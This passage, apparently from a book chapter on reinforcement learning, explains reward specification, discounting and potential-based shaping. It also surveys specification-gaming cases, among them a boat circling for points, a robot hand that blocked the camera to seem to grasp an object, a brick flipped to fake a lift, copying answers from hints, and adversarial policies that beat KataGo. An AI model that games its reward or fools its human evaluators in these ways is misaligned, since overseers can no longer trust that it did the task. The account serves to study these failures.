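The obvious next step is to reward language models for exploring. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of doing this with a four-billion-parameter model. They chose mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, each with a generous length limit.

The first attempted remedy was an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. The model could solve about the same share of problems at least once in eight attempts as it could under ordinary GRPO, but its entropy rose out of control early in training and never recovered. A policy can earn this bonus by producing noise, as with the noisy television.

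The bonus cannot be the whole explanation, because entropy also rose when Qu and colleagues tried a different approach without it. GRPO normally limits how far a single update can raise a token's probability. The researchers loosened that limit so that rare successes would count for more, but this solved no more problems than the bonus had. They argue that pushing the model hard towards an unlikely answer in one step weakens its existing preferences without properly teaching it the new answer.

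A third approach changed the objective to *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This is meant to encourage variety, since a second success in the same group adds nothing. But if the chance of success is zero on one attempt, it is zero on any number of attempts. Larger values of *k* made the results worse. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the objective shifting reward towards wrong answers, which narrows the gap between right and wrong answers.

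Qu and colleagues also mixed in easier problems, hoping that the skills would carry over. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved 13.6% of them per attempt. That figure was 8.2% when they added 256 easy problems and 2.2% when they added about a thousand. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which the learner tends to keep improving where it already earns reward, which hinders progress on problems where it earns none. In a smaller experiment, they trained the model on one hard problem and one easy one. An unrelated easy problem made the model learn the hard one more slowly than training on the hard one alone, while a closely related easy problem helped slightly.

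Ordinary GRPO still improved the model on these problems, from 0.6% to 13.6%. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will produce 128 failures in a row about 28% of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were just very difficult, and a lucky success could start the learning. Qu and colleagues found that the usual incentives to explore added nothing to this improvement.

### Starting from part of the answer

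The remedies that helped gave the model some of the missing behaviour from outside. Qu and colleagues' own method gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and tells it to continue. For each problem, they look for the shortest opening that lets the untrained model succeed at least once. They then train on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening, and reward only what the model itself writes.

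In the 20-step task, an opening that supplies ten correct choices raises the chance of success from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Qu and colleagues compare the approach to Go-Explore because the model starts from a point where it can reach the reward. But the model has no saved game, so it must later learn to reach that point unaided.

They think this works because a reasoning model often goes back over earlier steps, and so practises parts of the solution it was given. To test this, they told the model not to restate or refer to the opening. It then did better on problems with an opening, but worse on the same problems without one. Training the model to copy the full solutions worked much less well, leaving it with a success rate of 2.0% on the hard set.

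A fixed opening becomes too easy as the model improves, and a group whose rollouts all succeed is as uninformative as one whose rollouts all fail. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, therefore adjusts the length of the openings every ten training steps to keep the overall success rate near 50%. The spread of rewards within a group is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so it is largest at 50%. Over the last fifth of training, the openings shrink to zero length, so the model finishes by solving whole problems.

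*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of help separately for each problem. Every problem starts without a hint. If all attempts fail, the method adds one piece of the reference solution to the hint the next time the problem comes up, and if any attempt succeeds, it removes one. It keeps a hinted answer only if that answer gets a higher reward than every unhinted attempt, then trains the model to produce it from the original question alone.

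When a task takes dozens of steps, a whole solution is hard to obtain, and one bad decision may cause the failure. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, have a much larger model read one failed rollout, choose a point in it and write three short alternative continuations. The model being trained then tries three times to finish the task from the end of each continuation. The method discards any continuation from which all three attempts fail and trains the model on the rest, giving more weight to those that led to success more often.

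In one example, the task was to fix a division-by-zero error in a Python library, and the failed rollout had repaired only the reported case. The model made three attempts after each of three alternatives. It failed every time after the first, succeeded once after the second, and succeeded every time after the third. The second and third alternatives received weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

| Method | Model in training | Test, without help | Ordinary GRPO | With the method |
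|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening (Qu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition | 31.0% | 37.8% |
| Adjusted opening (Beliaev) | Qwen3-1.7B | Hard mathematics problems kept out of training | 30.1% | 48.2% |
| Hints (Phan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | Average of four mathematics benchmarks | 19.7% | 26.8% |
| Spliced-in steps (Hou and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 15.9% | 25.7% |
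| Spliced-in steps (Hou and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 58.4% | 61.2% |

The rows differ in model and test, so the gains are weak evidence of which method is best. Gains tend to be smaller for models that started out stronger. This pattern appears in Hou and colleagues' two models and in Beliaev's series of three sizes, where the advantage over GRPO falls from 22 points for the smallest model to 9 for the largest. Beliaev has not released the training code, and his matched computing budgets don't count the initial calibration.

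Most problems that the models failed at first remain unsolved. In Beliaev's experiment, the trained model solved about 17% of the problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. Hou and colleagues' method solved 18.9% of initially failed software tasks, compared with 8.1% for ordinary GRPO. All four methods also need either a person's written solution or a model many times larger that can already do part of the task. Qu and colleagues expect that an opening will not be enough where the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

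Too much help lets a learner earn reward without solving the problem. Phan and colleagues ran a simulation in which the full reference solution, including the final answer, was always visible during training. The learner could earn reward by copying the answer, and its accuracy fell to 1%, the level of chance, when the solution was removed. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when they trained a real model with full hints. Its training reward rose quickly while its responses shrank to a few tokens, and it did poorly on problems without hints.

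## Which parts of the specification decide what counts as winning?

A reinforcement-learning agent looks for the policy with the highest average return. For an episode of *T* steps, the return is:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward has the same weight whenever it arrives if γ = 1, but if γ = 0.9, its weight shrinks by 10% with each step of delay.

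The designer has to decide how much to reward each outcome (as Michie did when he gave MENACE a bead for a draw), how much to penalize each step, how steeply to discount future rewards, when the episode ends, and how to score the result. Changing any one of these choices alone can change the best strategy.

### Payments and step costs

Russell and Norvig, in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their AI textbook, use a grid four squares wide and three high:

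| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent runs into the wall or the edge, it stays where it is. The episode ends at either exit. Each non-exit square gives a reward of −0.04, and rewards are not discounted, so an agent that takes ten steps to reach the good exit has a return of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

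From the third square in the bottom row, the good exit is only three moves away, but the route passes beside the bad exit, where a slip to the right ends the episode at −1. Going back around the wall takes seven moves but avoids most of that danger, and it is the better route when each step has a reward of −0.04.

Changing the step reward alone changes the best policy:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
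|---|---|
| −1.6284 or lower | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Hurry to the good exit by the shortest route and risk the bad one |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all of reaching the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

These bounds are from the book's third edition. Solving the equations again gives about −1.65 for the first bound. Other policies are best in the gaps between the ranges, and −0.04 falls in one of them.

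An agent in the square just to the left of the bad exit is one move from that exit and two from the good one. The good exit is worth 2 points more, so if moves never slip, the agent does better to take the bad exit once the penalty per step exceeds 2 points. Slips make the longer route less reliable, which lowers the threshold to about 1.6.

In the same square, the cautious policy moves left into the wall. The agent stays put four times out of five and otherwise slips up or down, but it can never slip right into the bad exit. It needs five tries on average to get away, which at −0.02 per step lowers its total reward by only 0.1.

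The exit rewards matter in the same way. If the step reward stays at −0.04 but the reward for the bad exit changes from −1 to −0.75, the shortcut from the bottom row becomes the better choice by a narrow margin. A designer who thought of −1 as just "bad" might not expect the exact size of the penalty to determine the agent's route.

### The discount

If each step gives a reward of +0.01 and there is no discount, the agent never leaves the grid, because its return grows without limit while it stays. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth only 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, while going from the start to the good exit has a discounted return of about 0.5, so the agent leaves. The better choice switches at γ = 0.99, where staying forever is worth exactly 1, the same as the exit.

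A homework exercise from Montana State University shows the effect of the discount without any step reward. A robot stands in a corridor with a reward of 10 at the left end, 5 at the right end and 0 everywhere between. Suppose it starts five moves from the 10 and two moves from the 5:

| Discount factor | Value of going left for 10 | Value of going right for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.56 | 4.50 |
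| 0.7 | 2.40 | 3.50 |

The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.79, so in this corridor γ determines which end the robot should go to. Programmers nevertheless often treat γ as a technical setting, partly because a discount keeps the return finite in tasks that never end.

### When the episode ends

Russell and Norvig also put the agent in the bottom row, third column, and give it a deadline. It has plenty of time to go around the wall if it has 100 steps, but with only three it cannot reach the good exit that way, so the best move is up. The agent then has a 51% chance of reaching the good exit in time and an 8% chance of falling into the bad one.

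A deadline can also make the best move from a square depend on how much time is left. An agent that cannot observe the clock has to choose its move the same way on early and late visits, even when the best moves differ.

The agent's own actions can also end an episode. Go-Explore changed the rule for this so that each episode ended at the first death, because the agent had been sacrificing lives to get past hazards. In other tasks, the agent gets more reward by ending the episode early.

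### The wolf that ran into a boulder

In one such case, a computer-controlled wolf was supposed to catch sheep in a game. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, which introduces a translated Chinese news article, the wolf gained 10 points for a catch, lost 1 for hitting a boulder, and lost 0.1 every second. After training it for 20,000 iterations, the designers found that it was getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into a boulder and die instead.

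The account gives no time limit, so assume that a round lasts at most 20 seconds. Consider a chase that uses all 20 and succeeds with probability *p*. Its average return is 10*p* − 2. Crashing after one second gives −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. The chase is better only if:

10p − 2 > −1.1, or p > 0.09

A wolf that succeeds in 3% of its chases scores −1.7 on average when it chases, so it learns to crash into the boulder more often. As it chases less, it has fewer catches to learn from. If it still chases in one round out of a hundred, it catches a sheep about once in 3,300 rounds. Its success rate may never reach 9%, so it may keep crashing.

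A wolf that succeeded half the time would average 3 points, so crashing is the best strategy only for a wolf that hunts badly. But a wolf that adopts this strategy loses the practice that would improve its hunting. Because −1.1 is a poor score on the specified objective too, the wolf's behavior is closer to an ordinary learning failure than to specification gaming.

Small changes to the rules would have removed the advantage of crashing, or made it much larger:

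| Change to the rules | Return from a failed chase | Return from crashing after one second | Success rate above which chasing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −1.1 | 9% |
| No time cost | 0 | −1 | Any |
| Boulder costs 5 points | −2 | −5.1 | Any |
| Crash does not end the round | −2 | −3 | Any |
| Limit of 10 seconds | −1 | −1.1 | Any |
| Limit of 60 seconds | −6 | −1.1 | 49% |

Without the time penalty, even a wolf that never catches anything scores higher by avoiding boulders than by giving up and hitting one. It still has to make its first catches by luck, because it scores 0 whether it stands still or roams safely without a catch.

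The designers presumably added the time cost to make the wolf hurry. A discount would do that without penalising a failed chase. With γ = 0.95 per second, a catch after five seconds is worth 7.7 points, a catch after twenty is worth 3.6, and a failed chase is worth 0.

The evidence for this case comes from the designers' own account. One of them, known as Sdust, said the main problem was too little training, and that the wolf did learn to catch sheep when they trained it for longer. This is compatible with the arithmetic, because a wolf that usually crashes can still make an occasional lucky catch and improve from there. But the designers don't describe a run without the time penalty, so its role is inferred from the numbers.

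### Winning by half a point

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and each tries to control more of it than the other. A player captures stones by surrounding them. The game normally ends when both players pass in succession, and the score then depends on how the rules count the board.

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board. It received a reward of 0 for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). A win by half a point therefore earned the same reward as a win by fifty points.

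Suppose AlphaGo has a safe move that wins by 1 point in 95% of games, and an ambitious one that wins by 20 points in 85%. With either move, it loses the remaining games by 10 points.

| What the reward measures | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| Win (+1) or loss (−1) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Margin in points | 0.45 | 15.5 |

AlphaGo's reward favours the safe move, while a reward for the margin of victory would strongly favour the ambitious one. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point in the first game of their match. One result cannot show that the program gave up points for safety, but its objective would lead it to do so.

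The same objective can lead to poor play when AlphaGo is losing. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes its fourth game against Lee Sedol, one of the leading professionals, in 2016. Once AlphaGo no longer had a clear path to victory, it began to make threats that its opponent could easily refute, and some of them lost points. A loss by thirty points gets the same −1 as a loss by one, so the reward didn't discourage AlphaGo from giving up points.

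KataGo, a later program, also gives a little weight to the score, which makes it less likely to waste points when the winner is already clear. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* describes its objective as roughly the probability of winning plus a small amount for the margin.

### Winning on the count

The rule for counting the board matters just as much. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

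This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, choosing moves directly from its network without looking ahead. Even in that mode, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, but the adversary loses to amateurs.

The adversary wins by securing one corner and leaving scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. A human would regard those stones as dead, since they could not survive if play continued. KataGo passes without capturing them, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go, the adversary gets points for its corner because it contains no KataGo stones. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that KataGo gets no points for its own large area because the adversary's stones are still in it.

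When two people finish a game of Go, they normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo would easily win on the same final board if it were scored this way.

Many Go players therefore objected that the adversary had won on a technicality. In the LessWrong discussion, one wrote that KataGo had correctly identified the stones as dead and had nothing to gain by playing on. Another suggested that KataGo deserved praise for playing the way its human users would want, even though this lost the game under the computer rules.

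Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its network takes the rules as an input, and the researchers had switched off the options that make it pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. KataGo's usual training rules remove some dead stones automatically, but only inside territory whose surrounding stones could never be captured, even if their owner always passed. KataGo's territory in the example games did not meet that condition. At least one critic in the discussion withdrew the claim that the attack depended on a change of rules.

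KataGo's behaviour with search supports the researchers on this point. If the search is deep enough to reach the position after both players pass, it scores that position as a loss, and KataGo plays on. So the program could apply the rule, but its network had not learned to recognise these positions without search.

The same fact also limits how serious the weakness was, because few people run KataGo with as little search as the attack needs. A version of the adversary that used more computation won 88% of games when KataGo examined eight positions before each move, and FAR AI puts the attack's limit at about that amount of search. According to the discussion, KataGo's developer, David Wu, could not get the program to pass wrongly with even a small amount of search.

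Wang and colleagues then removed the technicality. They stopped KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory it could not lose, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a second adversary against it, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary won all 1,048 games when the modified KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when it searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the ordinary KataGo searching ten million positions per move, it won 72% of 50 games.

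The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before the capture. KataGo loses these games under any ordinary way of scoring the board. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

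KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. The original attack then almost stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a newer version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that another version of the attack won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move.

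The later attack shows that KataGo had a serious weakness unrelated to scoring, but the first attack better illustrates how a scoring rule can decide the winner. Changing the rule reverses the result for the same stones on the board, and a learner that was not rewarded for playing as people normally do found a strategy that works under only one of the rules.

### Can a reward express any goal?

In all these examples, the designer could have chosen different numbers or rules. Many researchers assume that suitable numbers always exist. This is the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time.

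*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examined the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. Reinforcement learning normally uses rewards of this kind.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that an episode can produce. For each, it proves that no Markov reward can express some of the tasks.

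One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. Imagine a robot that passes through room A and then room B. It turns left or right in each, and the designer wants the two turns to differ. Write A(left) for the reward for turning left in room A, and so on. The four policies have these returns:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
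|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | Yes | A(left) + B(right) |
| Right, then left | Yes | A(right) + B(left) |
| Left both times | No | A(left) + B(left) |
| Right both times | No | A(right) + B(right) |

The two acceptable returns add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains all four rewards once. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not help, since it multiplies both rewards in room B by the same factor.

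The difficulty disappears if the reward in room B can depend on the turn in room A, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for a different turn and 0 for the same one. Adding the first turn to the state would have the same effect. In longer tasks, though, the number of possible histories grows very quickly, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

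They also looked at how often the problem arises in small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them exactly. Most real goals are less arbitrary than a random set of policies, so these results are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers more recognisable kinds of task, including those with several objectives and those in which risk matters, and derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express them.

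Where a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues have an efficient method for finding it. They tried it on the 4×3 grid, with moves that slipped more often than in the textbook, and chose two policies that were very cautious about the bad exit. An agent trained on the computed reward soon learned one of the two. Agents trained with the usual +1 and −1 at the exits learned slightly different policies on average, because those rewards required less caution.

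Their method requires the designer to know the environment and to say in advance which policies are acceptable, which is hard in any large task. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

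## Can a designer reward progress without changing the goal?

In the 20-step task, an agent that chooses at random almost never earns the single reward at the end. If the designer also gave a small reward after each correct choice, an agent that remembered its first attempt could succeed on its second by repeating the rewarded choices and switching the others. Adding rewards for progress is called *shaping*.

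The example is unusually easy because the designer already knows every correct choice. In most tasks, a designer knows only rough signs of progress, such as getting closer to a destination. Like an exploration bonus, a reward for such a sign becomes part of the specified objective, and the agent may find a way to keep earning it without finishing the task.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent had to learn to balance and to steer towards the goal at the same time. Balancing alone was hard, and in the first 151 trials the longest path was only 7 metres. An agent that falls so soon will not reach a distant goal by luck, so the researchers also rewarded it for driving towards the goal.

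They did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their description of the result: the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Some later accounts have it circling the goal.)

If the goal lies outside such a circle, the bicycle moves toward it for half of each lap and away from it for the other half. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the bicycle gets 100 metres closer and then 100 metres farther away. The agent earned reward for getting closer and lost none for moving away, so each lap added to its return.

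### A boat that never finished the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case of this kind, from the video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none for getting round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

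OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. OpenAI does not say who the human players were, so the 20% is only a rough comparison.

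The targets were part of the game's original scoring system, and OpenAI did not add them. They probably work well enough for human players, who want to finish the race anyway, but the agent's only objective was the score.

The boat, unlike the wolf that ran into a boulder, is a clear case of specification gaming. It scored very well, and circling would have earned more points than even a perfect race. An agent could therefore end up circling in the lagoon without first failing at the race, although failing might make it try something else sooner.

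### Taking the reward back

The obvious repair for the bicycle is to charge the agent for moving away. Consider an agent that starts three steps from its goal, takes one step forward and then goes back:

| Move | +1 towards the goal, 0 away | +1 towards the goal, −1 away |
|---|---|---|
| From three steps away to two | +1 | +1 |
| From two steps away to three | 0 | −1 |
| Whole loop | +1 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, the agent gains a point every time it repeats the loop. With no discount and no time limit, it can earn more by looping than from any fixed reward at the goal.

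A penalty for every step does not necessarily stop an agent from collecting bonuses in a loop. In an example from Klassen, the agent loses 1 point for each move along a short path and gets 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the agent gets more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

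Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the second scheme into a general method. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the designer adds this to the usual reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged, whichever Φ the designer chooses. In the second scheme of the table, γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it rises from −3 to −2 when the agent steps closer and falls back to −3 when the agent steps away.

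To see why this works, take γ = 1 and a loop through three states that ends where it began. The additions are:

(Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + (Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)) = 0

In a loop of any length, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. On a route that doesn't return to its start, only the last state's potential minus the first state's remains, so a detour earns the same extra reward as the direct route between the same two states.

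When γ is below 1, the additions over an episode of *N* steps, each discounted in the usual way, come to:

γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. The agent's actions cannot change Φ(s₀). If the term containing Φ(s_N) is zero, the added rewards change the return of every policy from that starting state by the same amount, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

The γ in the formula is easy to leave out by mistake. With γ = 0.9 and a plain difference in potential, the agent in the corridor would gain 1 for stepping forward and lose 1 for stepping back, but the loss would be discounted to 0.9, so each loop would give the agent a small net gain.

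Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, only additions of this form are sure to preserve the best policies. Any other addition may be harmless in a particular task, but it will change the best policy in some environment. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to additions of the wrong form.

### Where the episode stops

When γ = 1, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state, after which there are no more rewards. Otherwise, the undiscounted return could grow forever, and there might be no best policy to preserve.

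The end state's potential needs care at any discount, because the term γᴺ Φ(s_N) depends on where the episode stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If γ = 0.9, the first exit brings 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and the second brings 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109, so the agent learns to take the wrong exit. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

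The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops, even if it stops because time ran out, which can happen in almost any state. Grześ points out that the same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it without stopping.

This rule cancels all the credit for partial progress. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is ten minus the distance to a goal ten steps away, so the agent starts at a potential of 0. An agent that goes straight to the goal gains 9 points over its first nine moves and loses all 9 on the last one, when the potential drops to zero. The additions also total zero for an agent that gets only halfway before time runs out, so only the original reward separates the two. A designer who wants an unfinished attempt to earn credit in the final total has to change the objective, and the theorem no longer applies.

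### Does it speed up learning?

The additions don't change which policy is best, but they can help because the agent receives them along the way. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these additions makes the same updates as a learner that lacks them but starts its value estimates from the potential. Choosing a potential therefore amounts to giving the learner a first guess about how good each state is.

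A good guess can greatly reduce exploration, but a bad one draws the learner towards useless states until experience corrects its estimates. The theorem sets no limit on how long that takes. The theorem is about which policy is best, and a learner may never find that policy in the time available. For example, the bandit learner whose estimates started at −1 never tried the best action.

The ideal potential of a state is the return the best policy would earn from that state. Using it would make learning easy, but as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out, the designer would have to solve the task first.

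Ng and colleagues also tested rougher guesses. In one experiment, the agent crossed a grid and received a reward of −1 for each step, and its moves went in the chosen direction only 80% of the time. They estimated the steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of that number as the potential, so a square at distance 10 had a potential of −12.5.

In another experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps remaining, based on how many flags the agent had collected. If the whole task takes about 40 steps, each new flag raises the potential by 8. The agent cannot earn the 8 points again by going back to the same flag, because the state records which flags it has. CoastRunners, by contrast, gave points each time the player hit a target that had reappeared.

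There is less evidence of faster learning in larger problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most studies reporting an improvement used grids or other simple systems. It adds that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have relied on direct progress rewards, which do not preserve the best policy. The designers had to check that the robots did what they wanted.

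### When a means becomes an end

A progress reward can also go wrong when it pays the agent for being in a useful state, because the agent may never leave. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small such a reward can be and still lead to the worst possible result. Their example has three states, and in each the agent can choose to move or to stay:

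- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. Choosing to move works only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually has to try many times.
- At the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The instrumental goal is unpleasant but necessary for reaching something worthwhile. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

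Let M be 100 and ε be 1/98. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 points per round of 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent and changes the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to +2:

| Policy | Average under the true reward | Average under the changed reward |
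|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | −1 | 2 |

The changed reward makes the last policy the best, although its true average of −1 is the lowest possible. The designer caused this with a reward only one-fiftieth the size of the reward at the terminal goal.

Staying becomes the better choice once the reward at the instrumental goal exceeds M/(w + 1), where *w* is the average wait in the common state. With a wait of 98 steps, the threshold is about 1.01. With a wait of 998 steps, it would be about 0.1. With a wait of one step, it would be 50, so a reward of 2 would not make staying the better choice.

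According to Marklund and colleagues, the failure is so severe because the environment prevents the agent from visiting the high-reward state often but lets it easily stay in, or return to, a state that is useful for getting there but has a reward well below average. If the agent had to leave the instrumental goal after one step, it would collect the 2 points once per round and go on to the terminal goal as intended.

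A potential of 2 at the instrumental goal and 0 elsewhere would also be safe. The agent would gain 2 on arrival, lose 2 on leaving and get nothing for staying.

Their theorem covers rewards that blend the true reward of each state with its *value*, which here means the future reward the agent can expect from that state, compared with the long-run average. In the example, the value of the instrumental goal is about 97 points higher than that of the common state, because the agent there is one step away from 100 points. A blend of 97% true reward and 3% value is therefore enough to make staying the best policy. The theorem states that any share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. Values are therefore dangerous to use as a reward, even though they make an excellent potential.

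Such a blend can also arise when nobody writes the reward by hand. In a common method, people choose between pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward to their choices, on the assumption that people compare the rewards within each clip. But people may also consider where a clip leads, just as someone who dislikes vegetables may choose them over ice cream for their health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge clips partly in this way, and each clip shows a single step from the same starting state, then with enough data the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

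Marklund and colleagues find a pattern similar to the three-state example in Atari experiments with learned rewards, which Borja Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. These cases do not confirm the theorem, which applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also say that a learned reward in a real task is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

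## What unintended solutions have learners found, and what let them in?

Unintended solutions can come from rewards for progress, like those that kept the boat and the bicycle going in circles. They can also come from faults in how a program measures success, in what a human judge can see, in how a game ends or in the simulated world itself.

### The underside of a brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent made no progress when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick. They reasoned that a brick well above the table must be in the gripper, so their program judged a grasp by the brick's height.

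In one version, the program mistakenly measured the brick's height from its underside, and the agent learned to flip the brick over (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). The underside of an upside-down brick is a full brick's height above the table, even though the arm has not lifted the brick. Flipping a brick is also easier than grasping one, so an agent is likely to discover flipping sooner.

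The two accounts differ on what the reward was for. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as an incomplete description of a finished stack, and suggest also checking that the brick is the right way up and aligned with the one below. In the original paper, the faulty reward was for grasping the brick, an intermediate step toward stacking.

Popov and colleagues had a second problem with the same reward. Some agents picked up the brick but did not stack it, because they would lose the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. In the published scheme, holding the brick earns 0.25 points per step and a finished stack earns 1. If releasing and settling the brick takes four steps, the agent loses 1 point before the stack is finished. That loss is small if the stack then earns 1 point per step until the episode ends, but an agent that has never completed a stack has only encountered the loss.

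The researchers tried several versions of the reward, and their final policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They also found that a reward for the finished stack alone was enough when they started episodes at random points along a successful attempt.

### A hand in front of the camera

A designer who cannot write down a good measurement can ask people instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward to people's choices between short clips of the agent's behaviour. People had to judge less than 1% of that behaviour.

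OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The human judges saw a flat image with few clues to depth and presumably preferred clips in which the hand seemed to be in the right place. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, which fixed this particular problem.

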